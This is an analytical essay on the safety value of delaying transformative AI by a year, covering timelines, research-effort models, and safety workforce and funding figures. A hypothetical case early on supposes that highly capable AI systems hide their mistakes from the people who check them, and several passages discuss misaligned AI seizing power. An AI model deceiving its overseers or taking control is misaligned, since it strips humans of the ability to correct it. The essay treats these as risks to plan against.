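# Estimating the safety value of an extra year before transformative AI

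## What counts as an extra year, and how its value is measured

The safety value of an extra year is how much one more year of preparation would lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. If powerful AI arrives later, researchers have more time to make it safe and governments have more time to write rules for it. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate, partly because people often mean different things by "an extra year".

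Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work, or to superintelligence, a system far beyond them. None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't tell exactly when they enter it, but they should still plan for the fog. Ord counts AI systems as transformative when they could take over the world if misaligned and are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

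Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

In this field, a timeline is the time from now until transformative AI exists. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which might last weeks or decades. Evidence about one need not apply to the other. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), Davidson responded to new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research by moving strongly toward shorter timelines but only moderately toward an explosive takeoff. Davidson's reason was that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop in which AI improves AI. An overhang is a stock of unused chips or algorithms that allows a sudden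 jump in capability when a restraint on developers ends.

### Three different years

An extra year most commonly means that transformative AI arrives a year later than it otherwise would have, for example in 2031 instead of 2030. AI keeps improving in the meantime, and the rest of the world changes too. An extra year can also mean a hold, in which developers train nothing above a fixed level of capability for a year. A third meaning is a deployment gap, a year between when a developer has a system and when it releases the system widely.

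A hypothetical case shows how much the values can differ. Suppose a company is on track to finish an AI system in January 2030 that can do most of the company's research. Systems this capable sometimes hide their mistakes from the people who check them. Weaker systems don't have this flaw, and researchers need nine months of experiments on an affected system to find and fix it.

With a later arrival, the system appears in January 2031 and the company releases it within weeks. Researchers have spent 2030 on weaker models that don't have the flaw, so the extra year is worth nothing for this problem. A hold that starts in January 2030 is worth a great deal, because the researchers finish in the autumn and nobody has built a stronger system in the meantime. A hold at a lower capability level, before the flaw appeared, would have done no more good than the later arrival. The value of a deployment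 gap is somewhere in between. Customers are never exposed to the flaw, but unless the company also stops its own research, it spends those nine months using a flawed system to design the next one.

In a different case, any competent outsider could find the flaw in a week, but the company won't let outsiders in until a law compels it, and the legislature needs a year to pass one. The later arrival solves the whole problem, and so does the hold if legislators keep working during it. A deployment gap that the company keeps secret doesn't help, because nobody outside the company knows there is a system to inspect.

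A later arrival also changes the world in which transformative AI arrives. Ord contrasts arrival in 2028, with the same American president and much the same companies and technology, with arrival in 2035. By then, different firms might be in the lead, China might have built a strong chip industry of its own or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have changed public opinion about AI beyond recognition. Some of these changes would help safety and some would hurt it. Ord suggests, for example, that people who warn about AI could have lost their credibility by 2035 because the upheaval they warned of had not yet happened. An estimate for a later arrival has to include all these changes, but an estimate for a hold can leave out many of them if the hold is short.

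### Units

Estimates of the value of a year come either in percentage points or as a fraction of the remaining risk, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Two people can agree on the fraction of the risk that an extra year would remove and still disagree about the year's value in percentage points. If both say that a year would remove a tenth of the risk, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%, the first expects a gain of 2 percentage points and the second expects 0.2, a tenfold difference. The reverse can also happen. If both say that a year would lower the risk by one percentage point, the first believes that it removes a twentieth of the risk and the second believes that it removes half.

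Fractions of the risk work better for sharing judgements about research or regulation between people who disagree about how large the risk is. Deciding whether to wait requires percentage points, because the downsides of waiting are no smaller for someone who thinks the risk is low. With roughly eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

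The units also give different results over several years. Reducing a 20% risk by 2 percentage points each year brings it to 10% after five years and to zero after ten. Reducing the remaining risk by a tenth each year brings it to about 11.8% after five years and never to zero, and the fifth year contributes only 1.3 points. So a figure for "a year" can't be used to value a decade unless its author also specifies which year it describes and which unit stays constant.

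The value of an extra year also depends on which risk it reduces, so two published figures are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome. Takeover risk is the probability that misaligned AI seizes a large share of power against its developers' intentions. This differs from extinction risk because AI might take over and leave people alive, and people might die out without a takeover if someone used an obedient AI to build a weapon. If takeover has a probability of 20% and half of all takeovers would kill everyone, a year that removes a tenth of the takeover risk reduces the probability of takeover by 2 percentage points but the probability of extinction by only 1, and it may not reduce the risk from the weapon at all. Existential risk overlaps with both, since it includes extinction and could also include a takeover that spares human lives, if that counts as a permanent loss of humanity's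 prospects.

The value of an extra year normally means how much it reduces transition risk, the one-off chance that the launch of transformative AI ends in catastrophe. This figure leaves out background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from everything else. People still face background risk while they wait, so the net benefit of waiting is smaller than the figure suggests.

### What the number is for

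The value of an extra year determines how much safety is lost when something brings transformative AI forward. If a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, and half a year is worth half as much, then a project that moves the date six months closer raises the risk by about half a point. To be justified on safety grounds, the project has to lower the risk by more than that in some other way. This test applies to an alignment technique that also makes models more useful, and so draws in investment, and to a safety-minded company that trains a frontier model in order to study it. The same figure also limits how much risk it makes sense to add in other ways to gain a delay.

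The calculation also bears on an argument for scaling early. Its proponents argue that chips and algorithms will accumulate whether or not developers use them, so restraint today creates an overhang and a more abrupt jump when the restraint ends. They would prefer that developers use them as they appear, accepting an earlier arrival of transformative AI in exchange for a more gradual takeoff.

### How much happens in a year

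A calendar year contains more AI progress now than it did a few years ago. The usual measure of that progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks and times them, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and an agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it gets right.

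METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, so a tenfold rise would bring them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

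With a later arrival, if the pace continues, safety researchers one year before the system that matters will have models with only about a tenth of its time horizon. In a hold, they could spend the whole year working on models at the level where the hold began.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Applied to the 3.6-month doubling time, a change of that size would put the yearly rise somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold, instead of tenfold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier METR update, also arrived at about tenfold a year but predicted that the pace would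 drop back in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no such drop yet.

Data on real work pose a harder challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own and 41 times Google's. METR would expect some gap, since its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and it warns that most jobs are messier. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap is also only a lag of about eighteen months, and the yearly growth rate would be unchanged. Naam's more serious finding is that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues,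 a year of real-world progress is a good deal less than tenfold, though four months of data is not much to go on.

### How many years there may be

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive range from next year to the next century. Among the shorter ones, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of revised forecasts, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

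Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Forethought's essay gives two arguments for a spread this wide. First, well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Second, the forecasters' own distributions are wide, which a headline figure such as "four years" doesn't show. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, had 2028 as the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years.

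Ord wrote in March 2026 and still gave 2038 in an interview with Robert Wiblin published in August, though he would not rule out arrival within nine months. Forecasts have since given early arrival more probability. Kokotajlo's March forecast implied a 28% chance by January 2029, whereas the lowest figure in the November update, which he helped produce, is 35% before 2028 for a very similar threshold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all been too cautious, though progress on near-term measures is weaker evidence about when the world will be transformed. The long tail remains, and such a large shift in a forecast over eight months is a reason to keep the distribution wide.

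The spread affects how much an extra year is worth. A year's postponement doubles the time left to prepare if transformative AI is due at the end of 2027, but adds less than a tenth if it is due in 2038. Anyone who accepts a distribution like Ord's has to estimate the year's value in both cases and weight each estimate by how likely that case is.

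## How added time turns into lower risk

An extra year lowers the risk only through what people do with it. Estimating its value therefore requires estimating how much useful work the year adds and how much that work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers have built several simple models of this. They mostly guessed at the inputs, but the models show which assumptions make later years worth more or less.

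### Early work and late work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good. One consideration, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours working late. People see distant threats poorly, so researchers who wait until the danger is close waste less effort on wrong guesses. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI might learn at the end that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway.

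Other kinds of work pay off more the earlier they happen. Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and, if so, redirecting it. Self-improvement covers training and better-run organisations, which bring benefits in every remaining year. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting people or investing money. Ord thought that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, until the movement had reached most of the easily persuaded people.

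Ord thought it plausible that these effects were large. Specific research in 2014 might have had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and work on growth or direction might have had ten times as much. But Ord was expecting a long wait. The expert survey behind the paper had a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Twelve years have passed since 2014, and Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so recruits have less time to make a difference and there is less reason to delay research.

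If transformative AI arrives a year later, researchers gain a year at the end, when they know best what to work on, and today's recruitment and training have another year to produce results. Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* describes how AI governance grew in ten years from a field that one researcher was trying to found to one with hundreds of practitioners. The essay also argues for doing direct research today, on the grounds that safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later.

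### Diminishing returns

Neglect matters because the first researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into mathematical form. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that people solve completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it is somewhere between x and y, and every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely. After a total effort of z,

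chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Each doubling of the total effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the threshold could be anywhere from a thousand to a million researcher-years, a doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 200,000 to 400,000. The gain from one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total effort z, so it raises the chance of success a hundred times as much at 2,000 as at 200,000.

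The formula doesn't suit every problem. If a known method is certain to work but would take 100,000 researcher-years, much of the probability of success falls at that figure, and the work that reaches it is worth far more than the formula implies. The formula also doesn't suit engineering projects that repeat tasks of known size. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the approach from single problems to whole research fields, which are a closer match for alignment.

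Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, then used it to compare work aimed at AI that arrives soon with work aimed at AI that arrives later. The value of a little extra work is

v = p × m

where p is the probability of facing the problem and m is the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, m is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the effort that the problem will receive before the deadline. If AI comes soon, r is small and each extra unit of work counts for more.

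Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that researchers could target their work on it 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these factors makes extra work on the early problem about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

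That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work follows. A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost at the deadline. In that model, the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. Both results are uncertain because the colleagues' estimates differed so much. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

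Cotton-Barratt's comparison is about one more unit of work, but an extra year adds the work of the whole field, which may be much larger by then. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year, and argue that longer timelines give these resources more time to compound. They also expect governments and other funders to spend more as time passes, which would leave fewer good opportunities for any one group. That would limit the difference a single donor can make, but it wouldn't make the year less valuable to the world, because the work reduces risk by the same amount whoever does it.

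### Three illustrations

Whether later years are worth more or less depends on how fast effort grows and how fast its returns diminish. Three invented cases show the range. In each of them, 600 researchers work on safety in the coming year and the risk starts at about 20%. The first two cases use a power law:

risk = 20% × (E₀/E)^b

Here E is the cumulative research effort when transformative AI arrives, E₀ is the effort so far, and b determines how quickly returns diminish. With b = 0.5, effort has to quadruple for the risk to halve.

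In Case 1, suppose the field grows by 21% a year and always has, which is close to the growth in recent counts of technical safety researchers. Past effort then comes to 600/0.21, or about 2,860 researcher-years, and this total also grows by 21% a year. With an exponent of 0.5, each year divides the risk by √1.21, or 1.1. That removes about 9% of the remaining risk, so the reduction in percentage points shrinks each year. The result depends heavily on both the growth rate and the exponent. Each year would remove 4.7% of the remaining risk at the low end of MacAskill and Taylor's growth range and 10.6% at the high end. With 21% growth and an exponent of 0.25, each year would remove only 4.7%.

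In Case 2, the field stays at 600 people. The coming year again removes 9% of the remaining risk, but the second year removes 7.7% and the tenth only 3.4%, because each year adds the same 600 researcher-years to a growing total.

In case 3, the amount of safety research needed is unknown. The case is adapted from Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which models a world in which enough safety research makes AGI safe and anything less leads to extinction. The amount required follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose the median requirement is 20,000 researcher-years, one standard deviation is a factor of three, and effort grows as in case 1. Suppose also that falling short leads to catastrophe only one time in five, which keeps the starting risk near 20%. The next year is then worth little, because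 the field will almost certainly fall short with or without it. Later years are worth more as the total approaches 20,000, and less once the field has probably done enough.

| Fall in risk, in percentage points | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 11 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: power law, effort grows 21% a year | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Case 2: power law, constant headcount | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
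| Case 3: unknown threshold, effort grows 21% a year | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The timing of the peak in case 3 depends on how hard alignment is. A median requirement of 5,000 researcher-years would move the peak to the third year, and a requirement of 100,000 would move it to the nineteenth, so people who disagree only about the difficulty can disagree about whether next year is worth more than the year after. There is no peak if a year's value is measured as a fraction of the remaining risk. By that measure, the value in case 3 never falls, and it rises from 1.7% in the first year to 13% in the eleventh and 30% in the twentieth, when little risk remains.

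Dickens asked how fast donors should spend money that would otherwise earn interest. The best rate peaked at about 3% of their capital a year with a median AGI date of 2050, but was 5% for the first decade if the median was only a decade away. In a rough version for labour, the field began with 1% of the capacity it needed and recruitment brought a return of 20% a year. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050. If AGI came in 2045, a field on that plan would have done no safety research, and one more year of recruiting wouldn't have changed that. Dickens calls this a toy model and points out simplifications, such as money turning into research instantly.

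Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model with around 40 adjustable inputs. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, much as in case 3. When funders could reach the steep middle of the curve, which the paper calls a "sweet spot", the best plan was to spend heavily until they got there. When they couldn't reach it this century, spending at a steadier rate did better.

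### Which year a shorter timeline removes

When something brings transformative AI forward by a year, safety researchers lose their last year of preparation rather than the coming one. Suppose transformative AI is five years away and the number of researchers, now 600, grows by 21% a year. They would do 600, 726, 878, 1,063 and 1,286 researcher-years of work, or about 4,554 in total. If AI arrives after four years instead, the field loses the last 1,286, which is 28% of the total. A year of work at today's size is only 13% of the total, so estimating the harm of a speed-up from today's headcount understates it by more than half.

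The 28% excludes research done before the five years began. If all of that earlier research still counts and the field has always grown at 21%, the lost year is 17% of the cumulative effort, and with the exponent of 0.5, losing it raises the risk by 10%. If none of the earlier research counts, losing the year raises the risk by 18%.

Losing the coming year could do just as much damage if the field also stopped growing during it. If everyone stopped work for a year and the field then resumed with 600 people, each later year would have the headcount originally expected for the year before, and the total would again be 1,286 researcher-years short. If research stopped but recruitment continued as planned, the loss would be only 600 researcher-years.

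These figures assume that headcount grows with calendar time. If it grows with AI capability instead, a faster timeline brings some of the later growth forward, so the loss is smaller.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Counting researcher-years treats 1,200 people working for one year as equal to 600 people working for two. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes this for alignment. Some research takes serial time, meaning one step must follow another and extra people can't shorten the wait.

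Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, gives a simplified example in which alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four projects that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people join. As a rule,

time needed ≥ the larger of (longest chain of steps) and (total work ÷ headcount)

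and recruitment reduces only the second quantity. If AGI is 26 years away, the four long projects finish with a year to spare. If a researcher's work brings AGI forward by two years, all four fail, even if that researcher has completed all 900 years of the parallel work in exchange. Soares uses the example against people who defend work that speeds up AI on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

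In this example, all the value comes from moving the deadline from 24 years to 25, so moving it from 26 to 27 adds nothing. If nobody knows how long the chain is, the value spreads over many years, much as in case 3. But hiring doesn't bring the peak in value any closer, because only time shortens the remaining chain.

Soares expects that many people can study how present systems behave at the same time. Theory is more serial, and progress in mathematics and physics has sometimes had to wait for a new generation that learned a flawed framework and was young enough to replace it. Soares also expects at most a handful of years between the first rough AGI and the point of no return, so adding money and talent late couldn't make up for serial time lost earlier.

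Several readers disagreed in replies to the essay. One pointed out that engineering is much less serial than theory, as fast technological progress in wartime suggests. Another reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. A different reader thought a rough craft of alignment might be enough if it kept each generation of AI safe for long enough to help align the next. If that is right, headcount matters much more and losing a single year is less likely to be fatal.

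Most research is probably somewhere between fully serial and fully parallel, and the more serial it is, the less a field gains from being large in its final year. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress. If the same applies to headcount, 21% more people produce about 6% more progress, and the last of the five years in the earlier example contributes 22% of the total instead of 28%. If the work were fully serial, extra people would add nothing and each year would contribute 20%.

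AI researchers would face the same limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Some computations in AI experiments must also wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, but not an unlimited number.

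*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that time still matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. It is less clear how much the limit from serial steps favours delay overall. Trammell is writing about research that makes AI more capable, and if serial steps slow that research too, they also push back the deadline that safety researchers face. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied the size of this effect, and suggests giving a fixed research problem to increasingly large teams of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping.

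### Whether early work still counts

The three illustrations treat a researcher-year from a decade ago as equal to one from the final year before transformative AI, which overvalues early work. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. That is a loss of 4–15% a year over 28 years, though their default setting was only 3%.

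If 10% of the useful research went out of date each year, the stock in case 1 would be smaller but would still grow by 21% a year, so each year would still remove about 9% of the remaining risk. In case 3, the peak would come about two years later. The effect would be much worse with constant headcount. A field of 600 people accumulates useful research until it has 6,000 researcher-years, at which point each year's work only replaces what has gone out of date. From then on, an extra year is worth nothing, and if the problem requires 20,000 researcher-years, the field never solves it.

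Early human work could also matter less because AI systems do so much more research later. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, alignment requires a certain total amount of research, no matter who does it. If AI systems supply 100,000 researcher-years near the end, losing the 1,286 human researcher-years from the earlier example reduces the total by only about 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' research, so the output depends on how well they understand the problem. A 28% cut in human effort could then reduce the total output by 28%.

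*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) supports something close to the multiplicative model. Africa argues that AI is rapidly automating the execution of research, but that people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. That forecast covers only a short period, though, and early human understanding would matter much less once AI systems could make those judgements themselves. Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel also doubts that human supervision will be the bottleneck for long, and would rather work on ways to oversee powerful models safely so that researchers can use them sooner.

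*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an incomplete research agenda can still direct capable AI systems toward work they might not have chosen on their own. If so, a theorist with a 30-year plan and three years left before transformative AI could still contribute something useful, and an extra year would leave the AI systems with a clearer plan to follow. If the plan is wrong, though, they may work on the wrong problem.

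## Growth of the safety workforce and its funding

The amount of safety work an extra year adds depends on how many people work on safety. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from 400 in 2022. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among part-time workers. About 600 FTEs were in technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying what happens inside them, up from 300 in 2022. The other 500 were in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100.

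McAleese listed every safety organisation found in a search, with its founding year and an estimate of its staff. The staff estimates are what McAleese calls intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research output. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 are still active, with 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. A curve fitted to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 gave growth of 24% a year in technical organisations and 21% in technical FTEs. The figure for non-technical work was about 30%, but a straight line fitted those data well, which would mean the percentage growth rate was not constant.

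### Testing the growth rates

The dataset has only one size for each organisation, and McAleese applied it to every year since the organisation's founding. The model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This makes the field look too large in the past and its growth look too slow. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. McAleese's 2022 analysis instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person to its current size, and its fitted growth rate was 28%.

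A rough check against the published table suggests that 21% a year is a reasonable guess for growth in technical work, despite the flaw in the method. Using the sizes in the table, the technical organisations that already existed in 2022 have 386 people, whereas McAleese counted 300 at the time. Growth from 386 to 604 in three years is 16% a year, which is probably too low because some of the older organisations have grown since 2022. Growth from 300 to 600 is 26% a year, which is probably too high because the 2025 search found groups that the 2022 search had missed. The true rate is likely to be between the two.

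The non-technical figures are much less reliable. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years means growth of 71% a year, but a lot of that comes from more complete counting. Twenty-five organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in the published table, which is slightly shorter than the full dataset. Either those organisations nearly tripled in three years, or the 2022 count left out many of their staff. If they didn't grow at all, the overall growth rate was about 18% a year.

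Some of the growth was real. McAleese found 45 researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, though a researcher can add a tag without changing jobs. Some of the 500 may not belong in the count. The table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI.

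### Who the count leaves out

Several readers thought the numbers for AI companies were too low. The technical table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 people make up about 15% of the technical field. One reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. McAleese had counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and accepted that many other employees might do some safety work. If the companies had three times as many safety staff, the technical total would rise by 180, or 30%.

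The table also had simpler errors. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research sprints, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the table now lists it once, with 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that the center's count should be about 18 FTEs rather than 10.

McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version of the dataset to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The reader who noticed this suggested that each search finds people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the latest count is also missing people, perhaps 50–100% of the number it includes, which would put the 2025 total at 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that the revision came partly from including more organisations and partly from switching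 to constant organisation sizes. The switch inflates past figures without implying that anyone is missing today, so the top of that range is probably too high. But the larger search did find groups that the first one missed, and a third would probably find more.

A constant undercount wouldn't affect the growth rate. It would raise the number of people that one more year adds.

### Evidence from 2026

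Nobody seems to have repeated the census in 2026. The best recent evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Its first full cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). A cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's analysis of its own admissions. The programme is moving to three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026), which would make room for about 360 fellows annually.

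MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. At that rate, 360 fellows a year would supply 270 workers, more than twice the 127 that 21% growth would have added to McAleese's technical total. Part of the difference is that MATS also trains people for policy and biosecurity, some fellows replace people who leave, and others would have joined the field anyway. But it's hard to explain the whole difference unless growth has sped up or McAleese's count was too low.

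The total number of fellows also suggests an undercount. MATS had trained 446 people when it published *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. If 80% of them worked in the field, the rate MATS gives for people who finished before 2025, that would be about 360 people. A single programme that reached full scale only in 2022 would then account for almost a third of McAleese's 1,100. Placement figures need some caution, though, because MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey had only 123 respondents, who chose to take part and were more engaged and successful than average.

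New organisations don't always add new people to the field. Resolution, an alignment research group, aims to have 40–80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small research non-profit, and McAleese had already counted the staff of both organisations. Government bodies were a modest part of the 2025 count. The AI Security Institute had 75 people across the two lists, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10.

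### Funding

Funding has grown much faster than headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

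*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for eleven funders. They add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Six smaller funders | about $29M | about $50M |
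| Total | about $554M | about $1,780M |

Many of these entries are guesses. Longview's figure for 2026 is twice what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate from partial announcements. Some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure because the two cover different sets of grants.

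Public grants for alignment research are small by comparison. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants. Total support has reached £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies support, gave a little over $5 million to 11 projects in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

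The companies' spending on their own safety teams is probably much larger, but there seem to be no good public figures for it. If we assume that each of the 90 people in McAleese's table costs $1–2 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be $90–180 million a year. If the readers who thought the teams were bigger are right, the total would be several times that.

### Pledges and payments

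Grantees will spend most of the money committed in 2026 over several years. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety non-profit, covers two. Resolution's grant is $160 million, but $52 million of that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The field will therefore spend much less than $1.8 billion in 2026, and some of the committed money will pay for research as late as 2029.

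The gap between assets and giving is widest at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI stock, and gave away about $41 million that year. These figures come from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Giving has since risen, with $1 billion in grants approved over eight months of 2026 and several hundred million paid out, according to a Chinese report on the same filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

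Only a small part of this goes to AI safety. OpenAI said the foundation's pledge of at least $1 billion over a year would cover life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. More than $125 million is for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and another $50 million goes to 163 local charities and news organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba wrote *Resilience in the age of AI*. An even split of those grants across the four areas would give model safety about $33 million.

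Much more funding could follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Nan Ransohoff estimates $37–100 billion a year, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and expects much of the early spending to go toward making the transition to advanced AI go well. Nobody knows how much of that will go to safety research, but 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year, more than all the commitments in the table.

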